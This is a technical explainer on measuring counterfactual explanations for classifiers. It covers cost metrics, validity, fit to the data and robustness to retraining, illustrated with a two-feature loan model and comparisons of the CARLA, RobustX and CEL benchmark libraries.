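# Measuring the Stability of Counterfactual Explanations: Cost, Validity, Fit to the Data and Robustness

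## Counterfactual explanations and what can be measured about them

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts of a case would have to differ to change an automated decision. The decision comes from a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into classes such as "accept" and "reject". Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a cut-off, usually 0.5. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. The applicant's original input is called the factual, and the changed input, with the higher income and everything else the same, is called the counterfactual.

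An applicant can use such a statement to understand the refusal, to contest it, or to get a different answer next time. To understand or contest the refusal, the applicant only needs the statement to have been true of the model on the day of the decision. A statement used as advice has to stay true for longer, because the applicant may need a year to raise their income and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues wrote that the advice works if the model varies little over time, if the lender freezes the model for that person, or if the lender promises by contract to grant the loan once the person meets the stated terms.

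A lender could also keep a list of all the counterfactuals it has issued and honour them. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, objected that this would take a lot of storage and that two almost identical applicants could get opposite decisions only because one of them had an old recommendation. Without such a promise, somebody has to test whether the advice still works.

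### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a lender looks only at income u and savings v, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its model computes z = 10u + 10v − 8, and the lender accepts when z is above 0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability, so z = 0 corresponds to 0.5. This is the base model, which is used to search for counterfactuals. The applicant has an income of 0.30 and savings of 0.40, which gives z = −1 and a probability of 0.269, so the lender refuses the application.

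The points where z is 0 form the decision boundary, here the straight line u + v = 0.8. Every point above that line is a counterfactual for this applicant, so there are infinitely many. Three of them show most of the ways a counterfactual can go wrong.

| Point | Income u | Savings v | z | Base probability | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.0 | 0.269 | The rejected applicant |
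| A | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.525 | A small rise in income |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.818 | A real applicant whom the lender accepted |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.989 | Very high savings on a low income, far from any data |

### Why the closest counterfactual ends at the boundary

The usual aim is the smallest change that works. Wachter and colleagues search for the point x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

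where x is the factual, f the model's score, y′ the score the person wants, d a distance and λ a weight. The squared term penalises a miss on the wanted score, and the distance term penalises every step away from the factual. The program solves this for one value of λ, checks the score, raises λ and solves again, and it stops once the score is close enough to y′. Nothing in the formula rewards going further. In a test on diabetes data the three researchers asked what would give a person a risk score of 0.5, and all three of the answers they printed had a score of 0.51. A higher target would have sent the search deeper into the other class, at a higher cost.

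The closest counterfactual lies near the decision boundary, whatever the search method. Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, define the margin of an input as its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and prove that every point nearer than the margin has the same label as the input. The margin is therefore a lower bound on the cost of any counterfactual. A point deep inside the accepted region cannot be the closest counterfactual, because the label must change somewhere on the straight line from that point back to the input, and an accepted point just before the change is closer to the input.

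In the loan example, a rise in income of 0.10 brings the applicant exactly to the boundary, where z is 0 and the model still refuses. Point A goes 0.01 further, so its cost is close to the minimum needed for approval, but it lies only just past the boundary.

If the lender retrains the model and the constant in the formula moves from −8 to −8.2, point A has z = −0.1 and a probability of 0.475, so an applicant who made exactly the changes in the explanation is refused again. Points B and C still pass, with probabilities of 0.786 and 0.987. Counterfactuals for real models fail in a similar way. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested counterfactuals from the Wachter method on altered versions of small neural networks, and only 52% to 68% kept the wanted label on average, depending on the dataset. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through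 the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also attribute the instability of optimal counterfactuals to their closeness to the boundary.

A counterfactual's robustness depends on more than its distance from the boundary. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models (2021)* notes that a boundary can shift a lot in one stretch and hardly at all in another, and that counterfactuals near a shifting stretch are at greater risk. The change from −8 to −8.2 moved the whole line by the same amount, which makes C look more robust than it is. Retraining can also tilt the line. A new model that computes 13u + 3v − 7 would still refuse the original applicant and accept B, which had a base probability of 0.818, but it would refuse C (z = −0.25), which had a base probability of 0.989. There are no past applicants near C to show that the new model is wrong there.

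### What an evaluator asks

Four questions cover most of what evaluators measure:

- How far does the counterfactual ask the person to move? This is its cost, the distance between factual and counterfactual.
- Does it work, in the sense that the method returns a candidate at all and the base model gives that candidate the wanted label?
- Is it realistic, meaning close to the data manifold, the region of input space where real cases lie?
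- Does it last when something changes after the search?

A counterfactual that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. Point A has a low cost and is valid, but a small shift makes it fail. Point C is valid by the widest margin, but hardly anyone on that income has those savings. Point B has a higher cost than A, but a real person has been in that position.

Realism is on the list because the search for the smallest change can also produce an adversarial perturbation, a tiny alteration to an input, typically an image, that makes a classifier change its label. Wachter and colleagues observed that the smallest such alteration is a counterfactual. Because the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, the researchers concluded that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness.

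*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) lists further desirable properties: changes that the person can actually make, agreement with known causes and effects, and a choice of several different counterfactuals. An applicant may care about these a great deal, but they depend on knowledge of the person and the features that is seldom in the model or its data.

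### What can change

A test of whether a counterfactual explanation lasts must specify what changes. Jiang and colleagues sort the research into four cases: the model changes over time, several equally good models exist, the person carries out the advice inexactly, or the input is slightly different. Of the 35 methods in their survey table, 18 address changes to the model, nine inexact execution, five changed inputs and three the choice among models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations (2026)* still uses the same four cases.

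The model can change after a counterfactual is issued, because the lender retrains on newer data or deletes some records and retrains. The counterfactual should keep the wanted label as long as the change is small. The requirement is limited to small changes because, as Dutta and colleagues point out, people may well want the advice to change along with the model after a major economic shift. They also prove that for any tree ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, there is another tree ensemble under which every counterfactual fails. No counterfactual stays valid under all possible changes, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify the change family, which is one particular way of producing changed models, such as using a new random seed or a fresh sample of the training data.

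Two models trained on the same data can reach the same accuracy but draw the boundary in different places, so a counterfactual from one can fail on the other even if neither model changes over time. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior (2026)* isolates this effect by changing only the final classifying layer while holding the representation of the data fixed. This altered how often counterfactuals succeeded and how far they had to move from the original input, while predictive performance stayed largely the same. As with a model that changes over time, the test is to keep the counterfactual fixed and run it through the other models. Kostrzewa and Zięba accordingly include new random seeds and network architectures in the same benchmark as added and deleted training data.

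Even if the model stays the same, the action a person carries out may miss the target in the explanation. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an explanation calls for a salary increase of £5,342.04, but few people control their salary to the penny. In the loan model, an applicant who aims for A and reaches an income of 0.40 instead of 0.41 lands on the boundary and is refused. An applicant who aims for B can fall short by almost 0.15 in income and savings combined and still get the loan.

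When the input changes, the worry is that two similar people get very different advice, not that the counterfactual's own label changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) describes two rejected applicants in similar financial positions. One needs a minor rise in income, while the other needs a major rise and several other improvements.

In the loan model, the applicant could also leave income at 0.30 and raise savings to 0.51. This again gives z = 0.1 and changes that sum to 0.11, so the point ties exactly with A. A trivial difference between two applicants, or between two starting points of the search, can therefore decide whether a person is told to "earn more" or "save more". *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity (2023)* treats such jumps as hard to justify to users and as a possible source of unfairness. *Issues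 with post-hoc counterfactual explanations (2019)*, however, notes that neighbours may get different answers because the boundary itself bends between them, in which case the explanation method is not at fault.

Robustness to one kind of change does not imply robustness to the others. Jiang and colleagues cite a result that, for linear models, robustness to model change and robustness to inexact execution are in general independent. In the loan example, an applicant could miss point C's savings target by almost 0.45 and the base model would still accept, but the tilted model rejects C even when the applicant meets the target exactly.

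### Three words to read with care

"Stability" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean that counterfactuals survive retraining, and the share that fail is also called "recourse outcome instability". It can also mean a score, such as the "counterfactual stability" of Dutta and colleagues, which is the base model's average output at random points around the counterfactual, minus the standard deviation of those outputs. The calculation uses no changed model, so the score only predicts survival, and a paper that reports nothing else has not measured it. Finally, stability can mean that similar people get similar answers, as in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. Artelt and colleagues measure the opposite, which they call "local instability", as the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a slightly perturbed copy.

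The meaning of "validity" depends on which model is used to test the counterfactual. Jiang and colleagues call a counterfactual valid if the model being explained gives it a different label from the factual. Dutta and colleagues report validity as the percentage of counterfactuals that remain valid on a new model. Their figure for Feature Tweaking, a search method for tree ensembles, is 18.7% on home-equity credit data. A reader using the first definition would conclude that the method rarely finds a counterfactual, but the figure measures how many remain valid after retraining. Separate names avoid this confusion. Base validity is the share of returned candidates that the base model puts in the wanted class. Validity after change is the share of those base-valid counterfactuals that a changed model still puts in that class, averaged over the changed models.

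"LOF" stands for local outlier factor, a ratio that compares the density of data around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself. A ratio near 1 is normal and one well above 1 marks an isolated point, so lower is better. A widely used software library also turns the ratio into a label, +1 for an ordinary point and −1 for an outlier, and several papers report the average of these labels as "LOF" too. On that scale, higher is better. Dutta and colleagues define the ratio but report the average label. Their value for a method called FOCUS on the credit data is 0.36, which means that 68% of the counterfactuals were labelled ordinary and 32% were labelled outliers. A reader who took 0.36 for the ratio would think the points lay in regions much denser than their surroundings, and would mistake a mediocre result for an excellent one.

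## Fixing the data, the models and the cases before scoring

Two papers can test the same method on the same dataset and get different results because they split the data differently, trained different models or explained predictions for different people. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), who present a software library and benchmark in *CEL*, say these differences make published results hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that most papers on robust methods compare against at most two other robust methods. An evaluator should therefore fix the data split, models and cases first, then use them to test every method.

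### The order of work

The benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba gives a usable template.

1. Split the data into four parts. Training data fit the models, an update pool stands in for records that arrive later, validation data help to choose settings, and test data supply the factuals. Kostrzewa and Zięba use 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%. For HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit, this means 4,145, 829, 829 and 2,488 records.
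2. Fix the scaling, using the training data alone. Fix the encoding of categories and list the features that no method may change.
3. Train several base models on the same training data, each from different random starting weights.
4. For each base model, draw factuals from the test records that it rejects, and give every method the same list.
5. Tune each method on validation records, using only the base model.
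6. Generate the counterfactuals once and freeze them.
7. Score the frozen counterfactuals, first on the base model and then on the changed models.

Kostrzewa and Zięba train five small neural networks per dataset. On HELOC, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) ranges only from 0.727 to 0.735, so a lender would have little reason to prefer one over another. The five networks reject slightly different people, so each has its own list of up to 250 factuals. The small Breast Cancer dataset has only 60 to 64 rejected test records per network, and the benchmark includes them all. An evaluator could instead use one shared list of the people all five networks reject, but this would exclude many borderline applicants.

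How much each change adds to the cost depends on how the evaluator scales the features. Suppose incomes run from £0 to £200,000 and have a median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) of £10,000. A £10,000 rise counts as 0.05 when divided by the range, as in Furman and colleagues' benchmark, but as 1 when divided by the median absolute deviation, as in Kostrzewa and Zięba's, so costs from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

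Encoding can limit what an explanation can express. *CARLA*, an earlier library (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), reduced each categorical feature to two categories, the most common value and everything else, because several methods could not handle more than two. On the Adult census data, a counterfactual could then recommend "Non-Husband" without naming a specific marital status.

The same researchers declared age, sex and race immutable on that dataset and counted how often each method changed them anyway. With a neural network as the base model, the Wachter method averaged 0.83 forbidden changes per counterfactual, while Growing Spheres, a random search that can leave chosen features out, averaged 0.09. A method that can make the applicant younger has an unfair advantage on cost, so its results belong in a separate comparison.

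Any rounding should be done before freezing. Rounding point A's income to one decimal place in the letter would put the applicant back on the loan model's boundary, so the evaluator has to score the numbers the applicant would receive.

### Keeping the changed models out of the search

Leakage means that information from the test reaches a method before scoring. Here the test is the set of changed models, which can leak through tuning, an ensemble or the calibration of a certificate.

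BetaRCE, one of the methods in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, shows how an ensemble can leak into the evaluation. It trains 32 extra models on resampled training data and looks for a counterfactual that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of such models would accept. In effect, all 32 have to accept it, because if the true share were exactly 90%, 31 or more would still accept about 16% of the time, which is above the 5% that the confidence level allows. An evaluator who scored BetaRCE on the same 32 models would therefore measure 100% validity after change on every dataset. On the benchmark's separate changed models, validity averaged between 97.0% and 99.3%.

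A certificate guarantees a counterfactual over a stated range of model changes, and calibrating that range on the test models would fit the certificate to the test. APΔS, which certifies counterfactuals against random shifts in a network's weights, requires an estimate of how large those shifts may be. Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the size from ten short updates of the base model on records from the update pool, and kept those ten models out of the scoring. On Breast Cancer the largest shift was below 0.008. In a small side test, they instead measured the shift on ten models trained from different starting weights and got 0.62 to 0.71. With those values, APΔS returned no counterfactuals for any of the five factuals they tried under each of three base models, so calibrating on the wrong models can stop a method from working at all.

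Bias from tuning is the easiest kind to overlook. RobX, the method of Dutta and colleagues, accepts a candidate only if its counterfactual stability score exceeds a threshold. If an evaluator tried several thresholds and reported only the one whose counterfactuals best survived retraining, the reported figure would be too high.

Kostrzewa and Zięba set the threshold without using any changed model. They score the training records in the target class and use the median score as a moderate threshold and the 90th percentile as a strict one. On HELOC, the moderate threshold was about 0.74 and the strict one was 0.88 to 0.89. On Breast Cancer, even the moderate threshold was about 0.99. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would have been stricter than the 90th percentile on HELOC but very lenient on Breast Cancer.

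A method can still have an advantage when the test models are different from the ones it used. BetaRCE's 32 models are separate from the test models, but one of the benchmark's eight change families makes its models the same way, by resampling the training data and keeping the base model's starting weights. Likewise, APΔS is calibrated on the update pool, and another change family adds records from that pool to the training data. An evaluator can report such families separately, or split the pool between calibration and testing.

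### How many independent results there are

Each combination of a counterfactual and a changed model gives one yes-or-no result. On the Wine Quality dataset, Kostrzewa and Zięba use 250 factuals for each of five base models and 200 changed models per base model, which gives 250,000 results per method. A baseline that returns the nearest real record in the target class succeeded in 82.0% of them.

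If all 250,000 results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.82 × 0.18 / 250,000), or 0.077 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 81.85% to 82.15%. But all the counterfactuals for one base model depend on the same decision boundary. If that boundary is unusual in some region, many of them fail together.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Its example is a network test that records a million packets in a single run, which is one experiment observed a million times. The guide recommends reducing each independent run to one number and calculating the spread from those numbers.

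Here each base model counts as one independent run, so the 250,000 results reduce to five averages, one per model. Their standard deviation is 4.1 points, which gives a standard error of 4.1/√5, or 1.83 points. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 76.9% to 87.1%, about 34 times as wide as before.

Even a weak correlation has this effect when the groups are large. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, gives the formula survey statisticians use for the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. It is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In the Wine Quality example, n is 50,000 and ignoring the grouping makes the variance about 569 times too small, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.011. The 250,000 results contain about as much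 information as 440 independent ones.

Treating every result as independent can make a doubtful difference between methods look certain. On the same dataset, the RBR method reached 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across base models. It trails the nearest-record baseline by 5.5 points, which is about 48 standard errors if every result counts as independent, but only 2.2 if the calculation uses the five averages per method. The latter is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Since both methods ran on the same five base models, a more sensitive test would calculate the difference between the methods for each base model and use the spread of those five differences. Papers should therefore publish the result for each base model as well as the average.

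Adding base models narrows the interval much more than adding changed models does. With ten base models and the same spread, it would narrow from about ±5.1 to ±2.9 points, while doubling the number of changed models would hardly affect it.

The spread also reflects only what the evaluator varied. The five base models share one split of the data, so the 4.1 points reflect the effect of different starting weights but not of different splits. Five-fold cross-validation varies the data by dividing the records into five parts and testing on each part once, after training on the other four. Any two of its training sets still share three quarters of their records, so the five results are not fully independent.

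### Two baselines

A robust method needs to be compared with at least two simple ones. The first finds the lowest-cost counterfactual, which shows the smallest change needed to reach the target class under the base model, and so how much extra cost the robust method adds. The second picks the nearest real record in the target class, which shows how much robustness a person gains just by moving to the position of an accepted case.

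*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025), which presents a library for robust counterfactuals, includes an example on the Ionosphere dataset that compares the lowest-cost counterfactuals and the nearest records with RNCE, a robust method. A counterfactual passes the test if it keeps its label under every change to the network's weights within a bound of 0.005. The lowest-cost counterfactuals had an average l2 cost of 2.95, and none passed. The nearest records had an average cost of 5.76, and 51.6% passed. RNCE's counterfactuals had an average cost of 6.03, and all passed. RNCE's average cost is about twice that of the lowest-cost counterfactuals but less than 5% above that of the nearest records, and its counterfactuals pass almost twice as often as those records.

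RNCE searches for counterfactuals that pass this same kind of certificate, so its 100% score confirms that the search worked but doesn't show how the counterfactuals would fare after retraining.

The baseline meant to show the lowest possible cost may not reach it. Exact solvers can find the true minimum only for certain types of model, so many evaluators use the Wachter method, which searches step by step and can stop early. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, APΔS had a lower average cost than the Wachter method on all four datasets, although APΔS also has to satisfy a robustness requirement. If a robust method has a lower cost than the baseline, the baseline has not reached the minimum.

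The nearest-record baseline should use the nearest training record that the base model accepts. A record that the model rejects is not a counterfactual, even if its true label is favourable. The training data for the changed models usually includes the same record, which may make this baseline look somewhat more robust than a new point in the same place.

### CARLA, RobustX and CEL

Three libraries cover parts of this work.

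| | CARLA | RobustX | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2021 | 2025 | July 2026 |
| Methods | 11 | 9 robust, 4 baselines | 14 |
| Data | 3 datasets | Example datasets or the user's own | 18 datasets |
| Factuals | Rejected records from the whole dataset | In its example, rejected records from the training data | Test records in five folds |
| Main measures | Cost, success rate, forbidden and unnecessary changes, nearby accepted cases, time | Validity, cost, robustness | Validity, coverage, cost, number of changed features, fit to the data |
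| Robustness to model change | No | Yes | No |

CARLA is now mainly of historical interest. Its *Installation* page specifies Python 3.7, whereas CEL needs version 3.10 or later. The code in its *Benchmarking* notebook also takes the first 100 rejected records from the full dataset, so the sample is not random and mixes training cases with new ones.

RobustX has five robustness tests, which cover retraining, bounded weight changes (one exact test and one probabilistic), alternative models and small changes to the input. None covers the case where a person follows the advice inexactly. The library's other measures cover only validity and cost.

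RobustX's published example demonstrates the code but is a poor template for an experiment. It trains one network on the whole dataset and explains records from the same data. The paper reports 102 factuals, but no whole number out of 102 rounds to 51.6%, whereas 66 out of 128 does. In the documentation's results for the same example, the lowest-cost counterfactuals have an average cost of 3.27, 11% above the 2.95 in the paper. With only one base model, a reader cannot tell whether a difference of that size between two methods is meaningful.

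The CEL study by Furman and colleagues fixes the most before scoring. They use 13 classification and five regression datasets, and run five-fold cross-validation with two types of base model, a linear one and a neural network. In each fold they train the base model, fit a density model to estimate how typical an input is, and explain the test records that fall outside the target class. For regression, the target is the original prediction plus 20% of the variable's range.

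No method came first on every measure. Most methods that explain one person at a time reached perfect validity on the seven classification datasets in the main results. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals but had only moderate validity on data with categorical features. PPCEF and CCHVAE combined near-perfect validity with a good fit to the data. Average computing time was 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE and 474.4 seconds for CEGP, which the researchers consider impractical for large applications. In regression, the Wachter method and CEARM both missed the target by about 0.1 on average, but Wachter took 7.4 seconds and CEARM took 69.5.

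Among methods that look for one recommendation for everybody, those that recommend a single fixed change did less well. AReS, which works this way, had a validity of 0.17 on the Adult data. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, which fix the direction of the change and let its size vary, reached perfect or nearly perfect validity. AReS produced closer counterfactuals where it succeeded, but a low cost among the 17% who were easiest to help is weak evidence about the other 83%.

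CEL does not test robustness. The metrics listed on its package page cover validity, coverage, distances, density and outlier scores, and none involves a changed model. The "robust evaluation with k-fold CV" advertised on the page means repeating the evaluation on different folds, with new counterfactuals each time. Furman and colleagues name robustness as future work.

An evaluator can still combine the two newer libraries, since RobustX accepts counterfactuals from other software and both work with PyTorch models. CEL can generate and score the counterfactuals. RobustX can then test frozen copies of them on the changed models, provided the copies are scaled and encoded in the same way as the training data.

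## Measuring cost and counting the counterfactuals that reach the target label

Once the counterfactuals are frozen, the first measurements need only the base model. The evaluator measures the distance between each factual and its counterfactual, which is the cost, then counts how many requests produced a counterfactual with the target label. Both calculations are simple, but a change of scale can multiply a published cost by eight, and a badly chosen denominator can make a weak method look strong.

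### Distance in the loan example

Let x_j be the value of feature j in the factual and x′_j its value in the counterfactual. The l1 cost is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|x′_j − x_j|. The l2 cost is the straight-line distance, √Σ(x′_j − x_j)². Point A raises income by 0.11 and does not change savings, so both costs are 0.11. Point B raises income by 0.20 and savings by 0.05, which gives an l1 cost of 0.25 and an l2 cost of √(0.04 + 0.0025), or 0.206. Point C raises only savings, by 0.55, so both costs are 0.55.

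For a given l1 cost, the l2 cost is lower when the change is spread over several features. An applicant who raises income and savings by 0.055 each has the same l1 cost as A, but an l2 cost of 0.078. A search that minimises l1 tends to put the whole change on the feature that moves the score most. Under the tilted model from earlier, 13u + 3v − 7, the smallest change in l1 that reaches the boundary raises income alone, by 0.146, whereas the smallest in l2 raises income by 0.139 and savings by 0.032. Wachter and colleagues chose l1 partly because an explanation with few changes is easier to communicate.

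Both costs depend on the units of the features. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its values from their median, before adding the changes together. A change of a given size then adds less to the cost when the feature varies a lot between people. A few extreme incomes barely affect the MAD, whereas they would affect a standard deviation.

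A simple count of the changed features ignores the size of the changes altogether. It is usually called sparsity.

Percentile-based costs measure how many other people the applicant has to overtake. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proposes two. The maximum percentile shift is the largest change in percentile that any one feature needs, so a cost of 0.25 means that some feature has to move by 25 percentiles. The total log-percentile shift adds up log((1 − Q)/(1 − Q′)) over the features, where Q is the share of the population at or below the old value and Q′ the share at or below the new one. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would give every increase a negative cost.) Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.105, and going from the 90th to the 95th costs 0.693, because moving up is harder near the top.

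To compare all these on A, B and C, suppose income and savings both have a median of 0.40, and the MAD is 0.10 for income and 0.25 for savings. Suppose also that incomes of 0.30, 0.41 and 0.50 are at the 25th, 52nd and 75th percentiles, and savings of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.95 are at the 50th, 55th and 99th.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| l2 | 0.11 | 0.206 | 0.55 |
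| l1 divided by MAD | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Features changed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum percentile shift | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Total log-percentile shift | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.91 |

No measure gives A a higher cost than the others, but the order of B and C depends on the measure. In l1, B's cost is less than half of C's. The two tie after division by the MAD, because savings vary so much between people in this example. C has a slightly lower cost by maximum percentile shift, but more than three times B's cost in the log version. An evaluator who picked the measure after seeing the results could justify either order. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists several more distances in use and notes that the choice affects results significantly, but does not settle on one. None of these formulas can measure how much effort a change would feel like to the person making it.

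A reader can interpret percentile costs without knowing the features. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on all applicants and another without those under 35, then evaluated both on the full population. The median young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and by at least 66 under the second. However, percentile costs depend on the reference population, so an evaluator has to state which population the percentiles come from.

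### Counting changed features

Papers report sparsity in opposite directions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the features that differ, and Furman and colleagues report the fraction that differ, so lower is better in both. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines sparsity so that a higher value means fewer changes. The direction of "proximity" also varies. It often means a plain distance, but *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the l2 distance divided by the square root of the number of features, so a higher value means a closer counterfactual.

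The count also depends on what qualifies as a change. A search that follows gradients usually changes every number slightly, so a strict test for equality counts every feature as changed. In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) found that six existing methods, tested on six datasets, changed between 89% and 100% of the numerical features on average. Their own method changed 29%, because a gate resets the remaining features to their original values. The breast cancer study instead ignores any change of 0.0001 or less. If incomes run from £0 to £200,000 and the evaluator scales them to between 0 and 1, that tolerance is £20, which seems about right for a salary but would be far too coarse for some other features. Rounding each feature to the precision people use when stating it, before counting changes, avoids the need for a common tolerance.

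A counterfactual with a low numerical cost can still change many categories. On the Adult census data, which has four numerical and eight categorical features, FlowCF moved each numerical feature by 0.048 standard deviations on average and changed 49% of the categories. DiCE, a gradient-based search, moved each numerical feature by 2.643 standard deviations but changed only 1% of the categories. The total change was about 0.2 standard deviations and 3.9 new categories for FlowCF, and 10.6 standard deviations and 0.1 new categories for DiCE. DiCE has the lower total cost only if a new category counts for more than about 2.7 standard deviations. The published numerical cost leaves out the categories, so it doesn't show which method's total cost is lower.

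### Putting categories into a distance

Most models need categories to be encoded as numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Moving from "rents" to "owns" therefore changes two columns by 1 each, which adds 2 to the l1 cost. If nothing else changes, the l2 cost is √2, or about 1.41. If income is scaled to between 0 and 1, raising an applicant's income from the lowest in the data to the highest adds only 1 to the l1 cost, half as much as changing one category.

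The R package in *counterfactuals* (2023) uses Gower distance, which puts numerical and categorical features on the same scale. It divides a numerical change by the feature's range and counts a change of category as 1. Furman and colleagues combine a Euclidean distance for numerical features with a count of mismatches for categorical ones, and weight each part by the number of features of that kind.

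Coding categories as numbers also changes the measured cost. In the German Credit data, Dutta and colleagues coded an applicant's current account as 0 for no account, 1 for an overdrawn one, 2 for a balance below 200 Deutschmarks and 3 for 200 or more, then scaled the codes to between 0 and 1. An applicant with no account who opens one and overdraws it moves by 0.33, while one who keeps 200 marks in the new account moves by 1. With one-hot encoding, both moves cost 2. The numerical code usefully treats some changes as larger than others, but placing "no account" next to "overdrawn" is a judgement about lending rather than a fact about the data.

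Dividing by the MAD fails for most one-hot columns. If more than half of all records share a value, the median distance from the median is 0 and the cost becomes infinite. Kostrzewa and Zięba use the standard deviation in these cases. For a category that applies to one person in ten, the standard deviation is 0.3, so entering that category would add 3.3 to the sum from that column alone. Entering a rare category would therefore cost more than entering a common one.

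### Why costs from different papers do not compare

Many papers use German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 records. Dutta and colleagues selected 10 of its 20 features and coded them as numbers. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) one-hot encoded the data. Both groups scaled all values to between 0 and 1 and tested the nearest-record baseline. Its average l1 cost was 0.80 for Dutta and colleagues and 7.05 for Hamman, Noorani and colleagues.

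Three and a half changes of category are enough to produce a cost of 7.05, so a cost nearly nine times as high does not mean that applicants in the second paper had to do nine times as much. Even the lowest-cost search of Hamman and colleagues averaged 1.42, so a reader comparing the two papers would conclude that an optimised counterfactual has a higher cost than one copied from a neighbour. The papers also used different base models (tree ensembles in one and neural networks in the other), and the published averages do not show how much of the gap that explains.

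Scaling alone has a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues ran the nearest-record baseline on HELOC with two scalings. The average l2 cost was 0.34 with features scaled between 0 and 1, and 2.71 with features divided by their standard deviations. Costs on the two scales do not differ by a constant factor, because the scaling also changes which features dominate. The cost of FACE, a method that reaches the target class along a path of real records, was 3.5 times the baseline's on the first scale and 2.2 times on the second.

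Cost also depends on the number of features. If every feature changes by 0.1, the l1 cost is 1.0 with 10 features and 4.0 with 40, and the l2 cost goes from 0.32 to 0.63. Kostrzewa and Zięba avoid this by averaging over the features instead of adding. On that measure, the Wachter method has a cost of 1.157 on Breast Cancer, which has 30 features, and 0.306 on Wine Quality, which has 11. The averages differ by a factor of about four, and the corresponding sums, 34.7 and 3.4, by about ten. But with averaging, adding irrelevant features that nobody changes lowers the measured cost of every counterfactual.

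One partial remedy is the relative distance that *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) recommends. It divides the average cost of the generated counterfactuals by the average cost of counterfactuals that already exist in the data, which is the nearest-record baseline. On German Credit, the lowest-cost search of Hamman and colleagues has a relative distance of 1.42/7.05, or 0.20. FOCUS, a lowest-cost search for tree ensembles, has 0.12/0.80, or 0.15, in Dutta and colleagues' results. The raw costs differ by a factor of 12 and the relative ones by a third. Scaling still affects the ratio. On HELOC, the relative l2 distance of another search, Feature Tweaking, is 0.47 with features between 0 and 1 and 0.39 with standardised features. Even so, the ratio is much safer to compare than the raw cost, and it can be calculated from the results of any paper that includes the baseline.

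### Reporting more than the mean

The average cost of 1.42 in Hamman and colleagues' results has a standard deviation of 4.16. Because a cost cannot be negative, a standard deviation nearly three times the mean points to a long tail of very high costs. For instance, if 91% of applicants needed a change of 0.1 and the other 9% needed 14.8, the mean would be 1.42 and the standard deviation 4.2, but the median would be 0.1 and no applicant's cost would be close to the mean.

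Two methods with the same mean can be very different choices for a lender if one requires moderate changes from every applicant and the other requires impossible changes from a few. The median shows how much a typical applicant has to do, and a high percentile such as the 90th shows how much is required of the worst-off applicants. Ustun and colleagues report the median and plot the whole distribution.

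### From requests to working counterfactuals

Cost is only meaningful alongside the number of people who got a counterfactual. Kostrzewa and Zięba start with coverage, the share of requests for which the method returns a candidate (a finite point that differs from the factual). They multiply it by base validity (the share of candidates that work on the base model) and by validity after change (the share of those that still work after the change). The product is end-to-end robustness, the share of all requests that lead to a counterfactual that works on the base model and, on average, still works after the change.

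| Method and dataset | Coverage | Base validity | Validity after change | End-to-end robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR-LIME, Wine Quality | 100% | 72.8% | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| Nearest record, Wine Quality | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| APΔS, Breast Cancer | 90.4% | 100% | 58.5% | 53.1% |

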